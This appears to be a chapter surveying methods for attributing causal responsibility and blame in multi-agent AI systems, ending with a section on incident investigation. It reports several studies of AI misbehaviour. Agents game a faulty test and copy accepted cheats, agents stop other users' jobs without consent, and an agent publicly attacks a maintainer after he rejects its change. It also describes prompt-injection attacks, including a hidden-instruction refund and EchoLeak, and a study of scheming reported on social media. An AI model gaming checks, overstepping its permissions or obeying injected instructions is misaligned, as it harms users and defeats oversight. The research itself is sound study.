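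An agent could escape blame by staying ignorant. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Given what the doctor believed, the doctor's blame for the patient's death is 0. A lawyer would reply that the doctor should have known about the danger and checked. Suppose a support agent refunds an order without looking up its date, because it sees only a 5 percent chance that the return period has passed. If the period has passed, the agent's blame is 0.05 given its own beliefs, but 1 given what a lookup would have shown. The second standard is usually easier to apply to a language model, because the log lists the tools the agent could have called, while its beliefs are hard to establish.

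Blame can also be assessed using what is known after the event. In another example, a farmer's insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 percent, and the neighbour catches one. If spraying never prevents a cold, the farmer's blame equals the probability of necessity, (30 − 20) / 30 = 1/3, so the farmer would owe $100 for a cold that costs $300. This amount is also right on average, because 30 out of 100 neighbours would each receive $100, for a total of $3,000, which is the cost of the ten extra colds.

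### Two cars on ice

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses the Shapley value to divide a harm into shares. In its example, two self-driving cars approach an icy junction from different directions, and they crash unless at least one stops. Car 1 fails to stop 20 percent of the time when it brakes, and car 2 fails 60 percent of the time. Neither brakes, so a crash is certain. If both had braked, the probability of a crash would still have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so braking would have reduced it by 0.88.

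The Shapley value requires a crash probability for every group of cars that sticks to what it did. Mu and Najib assume that any car outside the group does its best to prevent the crash:

- If neither car sticks to its choice, both brake, and the probability is 0.12.
- If only car 1 does, car 2 brakes, and the probability is 0.6.
- If only car 2 does, car 1 brakes, and the probability is 0.2.
- If both do, the probability is 1.

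Car 1 adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 if it joins first and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 0.64. Car 2 adds 0.08 if it joins first and 0.4 if it joins second, so its share is 0.24. The shares sum to 0.88. Car 1 bears more of the responsibility because braking would have been more likely to work for it.

The answer changes if we ask what each car's failure to brake added, given a definite assumption about the other car.

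| What the other car would have done | Car 1 | Car 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not braked, as in the actual case | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Braked with probability 1/2 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Braked | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.56 |

Car 1's responsibility is twice car 2's in the first row and six times as large in the last. The first row is the ordinary but-for comparison, which over-counts here as it did for the refund. The Shapley shares are the same as those in the middle row. They give equal weight to the other car braking and not braking, however likely it was to brake.

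The Shapley shares also depend on the assumption that cars outside the group do their best. If those cars instead brake only half the time, the probability when neither car sticks to its choice rises from 0.12 to 0.48, and the shares fall to 0.36 and 0.16. Both cars look less responsible because they are now compared with careless driving.

### Rules for sharing out a loss

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, start from the properties a blame rule should have. They study teams that act over many steps and share one reward. The loss to divide is the difference between the average reward of the best joint policy and that of the team's actual policy. For each group of agents, they calculate how much the group could have gained by changing its own policies while everyone else's stayed the same. They compare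 five rules:

- **Marginal contribution** blames each agent for what it could have gained by changing alone.
- **Max-efficient rationality** hands out as much blame as possible without giving any group more than it could have gained.
- **The Shapley value** averages what an agent's improvement adds over all joining orders.
- **The Banzhaf index** averages the same additions but counts every group of other agents equally.
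- **Average participation**, their own rule, splits each group's possible gain equally among its members, leaving out agents whose improvement never adds anything, and then averages over all groups.

| Guaranteed property | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total blame never exceeds the loss | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
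| Total blame equals the loss | no | no | yes | no | weaker form |
| No group gets more blame than it could have gained | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Agents with equal influence get equal blame | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Agents without influence get no blame | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Blame depends only on what an agent's improvement adds, and rises with it | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
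| Performing better never increases an agent's blame | yes | no | no | no | weaker form |

The last property, performance monotonicity, matters if agents learn from the blame they receive. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule with this property can also make total blame equal the loss, give equally influential agents equal blame, and give no blame to agents without influence.

The proof uses a small game, which we can describe as two agents repairing a server. Each can wait, apply a quick patch or do a full repair. The team scores 0 if both wait and 0.9 if either applies the patch, because the patch interferes with a full repair. It scores 2 if at least one agent does a full repair and neither applies the patch.

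1. Both agents wait. The loss is 2, and either agent could have prevented all of it. Equal treatment gives each a blame of 1.
2. Agent 1 applies the patch instead, and agent 2 still waits. The score rises to 0.9 and the loss falls to 1.1.
3. Agent 2 can no longer improve anything, so it gets no blame. Agent 1 must therefore take all 1.1.

Agent 1 has made the team better off, but its blame has risen from 1 to 1.1. If it were trained to avoid blame, it would learn to wait. Average participation avoids this problem here, since agent 1's blame falls from 1 to about 0.73, but it leaves about a third of the remaining loss unassigned.

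Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated grid world. One agent steers, and the other can override it but incurs a penalty for doing so. The second agent chooses its policy using a model of the first, so the team does best when that model is accurate. With an accurate model, the second agent also received the least blame under marginal contribution and average participation, but not under the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index.

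In another simulation, four agents all kept making the wrong choice, and the researchers varied how many had to change to improve the result. When one was enough, the blame assigned by marginal contribution added up to more than the total loss. When at least two were needed, marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame, because no agent could have improved the result alone. Average participation assigned less blame as the required number grew, while the Shapley value always distributed the whole loss.

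These calculations require the agents' policies, which an investigator usually has to estimate from a limited number of runs. In the simulations, treating the estimates as exact typically assigned an agent too much blame, and the error grew with the uncertainty. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a safeguard named after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Each agent receives the lowest blame it would get under any plausible set of policies. This avoids overblaming any agent, but the total blame assigned shrinks as the uncertainty grows, which weakens the incentive to behave well. They conclude that no single rule is best.

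All five rules also ignore duties. Suppose one driver runs a stop sign, and nothing else they could have done would have prevented the resulting accident. A second driver was obeying the law but would probably have avoided the accident by speeding. Under a rule based only on outcomes, the second driver is more to blame. An investigator who cares whether agents followed their instructions has to assess that separately.

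### Shrinking one's own share

An agent may be able to reduce its responsibility for a harm by planning a second attempt in case the first fails. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) examines single outcomes in settings where several agents act step by step and each sees only part of the situation. In one example, an assassin poisons a victim's water and would have tried again a moment later if the water weren't already poisoned. The victim survives only if both attempts are cancelled. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, the assassin's responsibility is therefore 1/2, compared with 1 for an assassin who has no second plan. Similarly, a support agent that automatically retries failed payments would be half as responsible for an improper refund as one that doesn't.

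The remedy is to leave an agent's own backup actions out of the count. For each cause in which an agent takes part, its score is

m / (number of actions in the cause + number of supporting changes − the agent's own supporting changes)

where m is the number of the agent's actions in the cause. The degree of responsibility is a weighted average of these scores over all the causes found. Both assassins now get 1. But the formula still counts changes to other agents' actions, so an agent could lower its share by acting only when it knows that another would otherwise do the same thing.

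Each agent's share of responsibility also depends on which acts count as causes, and Triantafyllou and colleagues think the modified Halpern-Pearl definition counts too many. Suppose a security agent can filter either a shop's refund form or its email, and chooses the form. An attacker sees this and sends a fraudulent request by email. If the attacker's choice of email is held fixed, filtering the email would have stopped the request, so the modified definition counts the security agent's choice as a cause of the loss. But if the agent had filtered the email, the attacker would have used the form. This example is adapted from one with a bodyguard, an antidote and two drinks. Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition starts from but-for causes. It keeps an action in the cause only if the agent would have had the same information when taking it, and treats the other required changes as supporting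 conditions.

The definitions were tested on a card game for two teams of two, using 250 games that one team had failed to win. When games had six rounds, that team took 12 actions. In at least half of these games, the modified definition misclassified at least two actions as part of a cause, and the but-for definition misclassified at least three. Correcting such errors changed the two agents' degrees of responsibility. The largest total change in any game was between 50 and 112 percent, depending on the rule, so a typical game would have changed less.

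Responsibility is hard to summarize even in a simple case, such as a five-round game that ended in a draw. The game had 19 combinations of a cause and the changes that would have turned the draw into a win. A rule that used only the distinct causes assigned more of the responsibility to the first agent. As the rules included more detail about the alternatives, most of the responsibility shifted to the second. The researchers knew every policy and every random value and could search all the alternatives, which nobody can do for a long run of language-model agents.

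### Scoring teams of language models

Applying the Shapley value to a team of language models requires a score for every group of agents, often from a judge model. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measured how stable such scores are by having a judge assess the same responses three times at temperature 0. The verdicts on the full team's responses split two to one for 5.34 percent of the scoring criteria, but 22.33 percent of the criteria had a split verdict for at least one group of agents. The Shapley value uses the scores of all the groups, so a judge that seems reliable on the full team's responses can still produce unreliable shares.

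The same work describes a case in which a method called SLIC misattributed an omission. None of three agents clearly opposed an option they should have opposed, so all three were about equally at fault. SLIC put most of the penalty on the one agent that had urged extreme caution, because that agent had added that the option might be considered "as a last resort".

The number of groups doubles with each added agent, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Aumann-Shapley value, a version of the Shapley value for very large populations. This method moves all the agents together from the baseline to what they actually did and adds up each one's effect along the way. For the refund that needed two wrong steps, it again gives 0.455 each. It reduces the computation but still requires a baseline and a reliable score.

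### Whether a joint outcome has shares

Some philosophers doubt that there is anything to divide. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, notes that in classical physics it makes sense to ask whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity, because separate laws give the force from each. No such laws separate the contributions to a refund that required both a wrong decision and a wrong approval. Either error alone would have cost the shop nothing, so any split of the loss depends on the rule used to divide it rather than on what happened.

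Baron, Beebee and colleagues argue in *How Much Did Each of the Authors Contribute?* that degrees of causation are unnecessary and can't serve the purposes people want them for. On their view, whatever a theory uses to calculate the degrees is already a real feature of the situation, so we can refer to it directly. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, defends the opposite view by pointing to ordinary questions such as which of two factories did more to pollute a river. But pollution from two factories can add up much as forces do, so that example doesn't help with outcomes that needed both contributions.

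Dividing a fixed total also makes one agent's responsibility depend on facts about another. If car 2 had perfect brakes and still didn't use them, Mu and Najib's method would raise its share from 0.24 to 0.6 and lower car 1's from 0.64 to 0.4, although car 1's brakes and choice would be unchanged. It seems odd that car 1 should be less at fault because of car 2's better brakes.

A better reply to the objection is that a division can be fair without measuring how much each agent caused. People who share a taxi can agree on a fair way to split the fare without believing that each of them caused a particular part of it. The Shapley value is a strong candidate for a fair rule because it is the only one that distributes the whole loss, treats equally influential agents equally and bases each agent's blame only on what that agent's improvement adds.

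This reply works when there is a fixed amount to divide, such as a repair bill or a training reward. It doesn't show that an agent is less at fault because others were at fault too. Chockler and Halpern note that American injury law often rejects that inference and may let a victim recover the full amount from one of several wrongdoers. Strassfeld notes in *Causal Comparisons* that calling one cause "more important" than another can mean several things, and his proposal for apportioning legal responsibility combines two of them.

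The shop can make many decisions without dividing responsibility into shares. To decide whether to replace the checking agent, it needs to compare the percentage of bad refunds the agent approves, which is 30 percent, with the percentage a replacement would approve. The shop can't work out either percentage from a share of 0.455 in one loss.

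## When agents influence one another

An agent often affects an outcome through the responses of other agents, and agents that work together can pick up each other's mistakes. Both make it harder to tell what any one agent caused. If the shop replaces its checking agent, the agent that sends it refund requests may change too, for instance by taking more care once some of its requests are rejected.

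### Effects that pass through other agents

Suppose the shop's support agent mistakenly posts a notice that all returns go by express courier today. Customers send back 20 parcels instead of the usual 10. A shipping agent also reads the notice and pays $8 per parcel instead of $5. Returns cost the shop $160 that day and would have cost $50 without the notice. The notice therefore cost the shop $110, although the support agent made none of the payments.

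Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, show how to divide such an effect. Let a be the actual action and a′ the alternative. Write Y(x, z) for the average outcome if all agents afterwards act as they would have after action x, while the rest of the world develops as it would have after action z. The total effect of switching to a′ is then

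Y(a′, a′) − Y(a, a) = [Y(a′, a) − Y(a, a)] + [Y(a′, a′) − Y(a′, a)]

The first bracket is the part that passes through the agents' later actions, and the second is the part that passes through the environment. If the shipping agent had acted as though there were no notice, the 20 parcels would have cost $100, which is $60 less. If the customers had done the same, there would have been only 10 parcels, costing $50, which is another $50 less. So $60 of the $110 went through the shipping agent and $50 through the customers.

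The order of the changes matters, as it did in Sharma's split between infrastructure and policy. If we change the customers first, they account for $80 and the shipping agent for $30. The $30 that shifts between them when the order changes arose only because there were both more parcels and a more expensive courier. Triantafyllou and colleagues always change the agents first.

Triantafyllou and colleagues applied the method to a simulated hospital, where an AI recommends treatments and a clinician can override it. In one run the treatment failed, but it would have had an 82 percent chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at a particular step. Of the override's effect, 54.4 percent passed through the patient's condition and 45.6 percent through later decisions by the AI and the clinician. A Shapley calculation divides the second part between the AI and the clinician, and attributes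 26.5 percent of the total effect to the AI's responses. The researchers suggest that a clinician who couldn't have foreseen those responses should bear only the other 73.5 percent of the blame.

The method needs a causal model of all the agents and an untestable assumption about the noise. It also assigns no share of an effect to an agent that works only by instructing others. In a grid world, a language model planned the deliveries and two trained agents carried them out. When the researchers forced one trained agent to pick up a different object, the planner changed its delivery instructions, but its share of the effect was zero because only the trained agents' moves directly changed the grid world. In a team led by a manager agent, the method would hide the manager's influence.

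### Copying, shared conditions or the same model

Suppose five support agents all start refunding late returns in the same week. The right fix depends on the cause. One agent may have started, and the others copied it after reading its notes. They may all have received the same misleading message, or they may all run the same model, which makes this mistake wherever it is deployed.

Observers can rarely tell from logs alone whether one agent influenced another. *Who Matters to Whom?* (2026) describes this difficulty, which economists call the reflection problem. An agent and its peers influence each other and may share conditions that nobody recorded, so an observer can't isolate the peers' influence unless something external changes what the peers do. Agents in contact may also have been alike before they connected. To address this, *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social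 Dynamics* (2026) tracked how the similarity between neighbours on a social network for language-model agents changed the longer they were connected. The results were consistent with influence, but neighbours could also grow alike because they are exposed to the same topics.

Experiments can supply the outside change.

| Explanation | Experiment | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| The agents copied one another | Randomly vary what each agent sees of the others' work | Behaviour follows what the agent saw |
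| They faced the same conditions | Deal out the same inputs so that agents in a group no longer share one | The agents stop acting in unison |
| They run the same model | Run copies without contact, then swap in other models | Copies still act alike, and mixed groups do so less |

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, tested how shared conditions affect agents that cannot communicate. Four copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol each decided whether to take part in an activity, and the group did best if a third of its members took part. When all four prompts contained the same random identifier, 91 percent of groups were unanimous, compared with 19 percent expected from independent choices. The model seemed to read the identifier as a number and take part if it fell in the lowest third of the range. When each copy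 had a different identifier, the groups did about as well as they would have with independent choices. With no identifier, the four prompts were again identical, but only 39 percent of groups were unanimous, close to the 33 percent expected from independent choices.

Four agents may act in unison only because they read the same line, and an investigator might wrongly suspect that they had communicated. This may happen even when the agents use different models. Given the same identifiers, GPT-6 Sol and two of Google's Gemini models made the same choice 91 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent expected by chance.

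*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the effect of shared inputs even more cleanly. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same random number. In another, the researchers distributed the same 24 numbers so that each agent in a group saw a different one. Both conditions used the same full set of prompts, so only the grouping could explain a difference in group performance.

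Copies of one model can also share blind spots. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a model observed the same teammate in the card game Hanabi. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, all three were wrong together 1.66 times as often as expected from the difficulty of the case and the model's accuracy. Two smaller models showed no such excess. The shop's 9 percent chance of a loss on a tampered message assumed that its two agents' errors were independent. If both agents fall for exactly the same messages, the chance is 30 percent, and the second agent adds no protection.

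Researchers measure influence by comparing agents that are exposed to other agents with agents that are isolated. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that seeing other agents' recommendations changed the recommendations of all 13 models tested. But contact can also change how agents respond outside the task. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) gave identical copies of a Qwen model private briefs on a budget decision and let some of them talk for 30 rounds. Afterwards, the answers of the agents that had talked to an unrelated personality questionnaire had shifted more than those of agents that had only read the briefs, by 0.92 points in one scenario and 0.91 in another, summed over five traits.

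Another set of agents made as many calls to the model as the agents that conversed, but wrote alone. Their answers shifted by 0.69 and 0.71 points more than those of the agents that had only read the briefs. About three quarters of the apparent effect of conversation therefore occurred without any conversation, and the remaining difference wasn't statistically significant. Zheng and colleagues also warn that agents that have talked to each other are no longer separate observations, so eight agents in one conversation count as one data point.

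When nobody can run an experiment, some behaviours are better evidence of copying than others. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied OpenAI agents that used a public wiki to share answers to a timed test. For each pair of alternative wordings, they estimated how often agents would use one when the page showed only the other, then added the two rates. The sum averaged 9 percent for terms coined on the wiki, such as "R4" for the fourth question, and 28 percent for habits such as capitalisation. A coined term that many agents use has very probably spread by copying, while agents may share a capitalisation habit because the model already writes that way. The logs show what was visible to each agent but not what it read.

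### What counts as one agent

Copies also make it unclear how many agents there are to blame. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, after which something breaks into a defence contractor's network. The copies start out identical, but each has its own task and memory, so the assistant and its copies could count as one agent or 18.

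Arbel and colleagues would draw the boundaries between agents around shared goals. They compare two pairs of identical twins, each named Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame for whatever either twin does. In the first pair, Betty doesn't care about Anna, so punishing Anna will never deter Betty, and the law should treat them as two agents. In the second, both twins are content whenever either gets what she wants, so only punishing both will work, and the law should treat them as one agent.

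That criterion suits deterrence, but for finding causes it is more useful to count whatever investigators can change separately as one unit. Deleting a misleading note changes one conversation, correcting a prompt changes every agent that uses it, and retraining changes every copy of the model. The same 18 copies can therefore be one unit when investigators consider retraining and 18 when they consider deleting a note.

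### One accepted cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one wrong test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the wrong test anyway. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone.

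In teams, the agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with each submission labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. But these records came from live teammates, so the comparison isn't randomized. If a problem made cheating tempting, teammates would be more likely to cheat, and so would the next agent, whatever the record showed.

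The cheating started with an instruction the agents shared, not with a teammate. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent of the agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record but without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

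Other experiments planted the record and varied how many accepted cheats it contained, which does isolate the effect of seeing one. The last column below gives Tian and Pearl's bounds on the probability that an agent that cheated after seeing one accepted cheat would have stayed honest had it seen none.

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | Cheated with one in view | Probability that seeing it was necessary |
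|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 54–58% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 90–100% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 71–100% |

Nearly every gpt-5.6-luna agent cheated after seeing a record of a cheat, but over 40 percent of those that cheated would have done so without seeing it. An investigator could attribute cheating to the record with much more confidence for gpt-4.1 agents.

Approval explains part of the influence. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. The record also shows agents how to cheat, which may be why rejection offers limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. Much of the apparent peer pressure is the effect of seeing an approved example, even one that doesn't come from another agent. All 84 agents copied the cheat when the record presented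 it as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 did when it appeared as their own earlier attempt.

The influence also stayed mostly within one conversation. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't seen one. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent.

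Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the code of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and the others 2 percent. This is an association, since nobody assigned the later cheaters to their neighbours. Vaid got better evidence by varying whether honest agents in a network warned the others. Three rounds after the first measured round, 30 percent of agents cheated in networks without warnings and 12 percent in networks with them. By Zheng and colleagues' reasoning, though, the sample size for this comparison is 12 networks, not thousands of agents. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

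An accepted cheat causes more cheating only if the model that sees it is also susceptible to its influence. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

### Checks that nobody makes

Agents can also influence one another by leaving a job to someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same Anthropic model. In one task, they had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

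With Mythos Preview, the most capable of five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 5 points or less for the other two models. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A model's behaviour alone, or in one team, is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another team.

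Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. A judge model recorded whether any agent in a run had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. In the sepsis task, the single agent's average advantage over the team fell from 24.1 points to 3.9 once the analysis controlled for these three behaviours, so they statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. In the news task they accounted for only 16 percent, which wasn't significant.

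As Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge, the 84 percent is not a causal estimate, because they observed these behaviours rather than assigning them. Another reason for doubt is that the judge knew each run's final result before reading the transcripts. A third is that agents can notice missed patients only if the program misses some, so this behaviour partly depends on the score it is supposed to explain.

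The remedies give stronger evidence because the researchers assigned them to runs. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the team's sepsis score by 26.4 points on average. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 31.8 points. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the whole system and fix any safety problem in it did not reliably close the gap. Neither did a group chat or having the agents review each other's work. If the coders had merely lacked permission to act, telling all of them to act should have worked about as well as naming one.

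This affects who can be blamed for an omission. Any of the eight coders might have prevented the harm by testing the complete program, so each one's failure to test may pass the but-for test. But if omissions count as causes only when the agent was supposed to act, nobody on the ordinary team can be blamed, because the manager divided up the work without making anyone responsible for the complete program. Appointing a safety lead makes the check more likely and allows its omission to be attributed to someone.

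### One agent for each user

The agents in those teams shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that serve different users and compete for a limited resource. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, it compares a coordinator that serves everyone with teams in which each user has a separate agent. The agents could exchange messages in only some of the teams.

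In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget for computing jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 percent of the best possible value, compared with 30 percent for a team with messages and 7 percent for a silent team. Larger teams had more passive members. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the share that did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. Messages didn't always help. In a clinic-booking setting where agents could also read shared patient notes, silent Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0 percent of cases, compared with 69.5 percent for teams with messages.

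The comparison identifies the effect of replacing one agent with several, but this changes many things at once. For example, the coordinator sees every request, while a team has to share information and decide who acts. Finding out which difference matters requires changing each one separately.

Paliskara and colleagues studied group orders and bookings in which one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94 to 99 percent of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed it had been sent the request, but the request was in that agent's context by then in only 47 to 67 percent. The researchers then reran failed Opus 5 runs with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Agents honoured the request in 73.1 percent of these reruns, compared with 45.5 percent of placebo reruns, in which nothing was changed. The rule's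 effect on these runs was therefore about 28 percentage points. When only a team lead could check out, agents honoured the request in 47.4 percent of reruns, hardly better than the placebo.

When the log of a failed order seems to show an agent ignoring a colleague's message, the agent often hadn't received the message yet, so blaming the agent would be a mistake. It would also be a mistake to assume that every team needs a leader because the sepsis team did.

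### When one agent is worth blaming

A practical test is to put another agent in the same position. If a fresh copy does the same thing, it makes more sense to look for the cause in the model or the setup than in the original agent. Another gpt-5.6-luna agent would almost certainly have copied the accepted cheat too, but Claude Opus 5.5 would probably have reported the faulty test. The operator could therefore change either the model or the record, but replacing one copy with another would not help.

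Blaming a single agent is more informative when it did something that others in its place would not have done. In the shared-budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. The log records which agent was responsible and which user lost out. But runs with this interference usually had higher group scores, so an investigator who looked only at those scores would credit the agent for an action that the other user has reason to complain about.

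## Investigating real incidents and assigning liability

Researchers who plant an error or rerun a team of agents have a full record of what happened. People investigating a real incident often work outside the company that ran the agent and may have little more than a news report or a screenshot. What they can conclude depends largely on which records somebody kept.

### Three classes of cause

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields and sort the causes of an incident into three classes. System factors stay the same wherever the agent works and include its training data, learning methods, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors are specific to the situation, such as an unclear task, a broken tool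 or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry it out. Ezell and colleagues use this last term only for visible flaws in behaviour and don't assume that agents think as people do.

The improper refund has possible causes in every class.

| Possible cause | Class | Records that would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffolding doesn't screen messages for hidden instructions | System | Logs and documentation of the filter |
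| A model update made the agent more obedient to text it reads | System | Model version and change logs |
| The customer's message contained a hidden instruction | Contextual | The message exactly as the agent received it |
| The order database returned an old status | Contextual | The tool's reply and its state at the time |
| The agent took the instruction for the shop's own | Cognitive | Reasoning text and actions |
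| The agent recognised the trick and complied anyway | Cognitive | Reasoning text and actions |

Several of these can apply to the same refund, because cognitive errors arise from system and contextual factors. The classes mainly help people find repairs. For example, the developer can improve the filter, and the shop can limit what the refund tool pays without a person's approval.

The last two rows fall in the same class and require the same records, although one describes a mistake and the other misalignment. Ezell and colleagues present their framework as a source of hypotheses, so investigators still have to test the entries in such a table.

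They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public information showed that the scaffolding had let the email through, but it couldn't show whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

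### What to record, and for how long

Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to give the exact version of the model and system, settings such as the random seed, a description of the tools, and logs with private details removed. Developers and the companies that deploy agents should keep much more in case an investigator asks for it, including the inputs and outputs of every component, a history of changes to the system, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. Replay depends on the same records and on access to the original version of the model.

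Storage costs and privacy limit how long companies keep logs. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and Anthropic and OpenAI had each agreed with some customers to store nothing. If a shop discovers its bad refunds in a quarterly audit, most of the evidence could be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where agents make purchases or help with financial decisions, even if nobody has reported a problem.

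Good records at one company don't help much if nobody collects them across companies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds that regulators and databases define incidents differently. If the checking agent blocks a bad refund, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, could count it as a near miss. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers only harm that has occurred. California's SB 53 covers some events without harm, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

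Other high-risk industries track near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for AI. This gap makes attribution harder. In the refund model, the first agent falls for 30 percent of tampered messages, but only 9 percent lead to a loss. Someone who sees only the losses will think the first agent is much more reliable than it is.

Reporting forms also differ in how they cover causes. In the European Commission's template, the reporter states what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the root cause for a later report. The OECD asks whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor. The shop would struggle to answer that, because the loss would not have happened without both the decision and the approval. Sidhu and colleagues trace such differences to a lack of agreement about whether a report should explain an incident or only flag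 it for investigation. There is also no rule for counting incidents, so if one flaw in a model leads a thousand shops to pay bad refunds, that could be one incident or a thousand.

### Scheming reported on social media

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for real cases without any help from AI companies. They used posts on X, formerly Twitter, in which people had shared their conversations with AI systems, and worked in four steps:

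1. Search for posts that mention AI together with words suggesting scheming or alarm, and that contain an image or a link to a chat. This gave 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026.
2. Have a cheap language model discard the clearly irrelevant ones, which left 183,420.
3. Have Claude Opus 4.6 score the rest from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. Of these, 895 scored at least 5.
4. Merge posts about the same event and remove experiments, which left 698 incidents.

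The 698 incidents are "scheming-related", which requires either a misaligned goal or concealment, whereas scheming requires both. A score of 5 means a scheming-related explanation is more plausible than a mundane one, though the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor. Nearly three quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, and only one scored 8.

In that case, an agent proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". The agent's owner later released its system prompt, which hadn't been written to produce such behaviour. Most screenshots come without such evidence, so a reader can't tell what the agent's instructions were.

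To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Opus 4.6's agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.77, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe as better than the agreement between humans. That comparison favors the model because the consensus was usually an average of the two experts' scores. Averaging removes some of each person's error, so the consensus is easier to agree with than a single expert. The researchers had also picked Opus 4.6 from nine models because it did best on these 52 posts.

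Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. More capable models, wider use of agents or a greater readiness to post could each explain the difference. Shaffer Shane and colleagues can't separate these explanations because they don't know how many conversations ended without an incident.

### Why malfunction is hard to exclude

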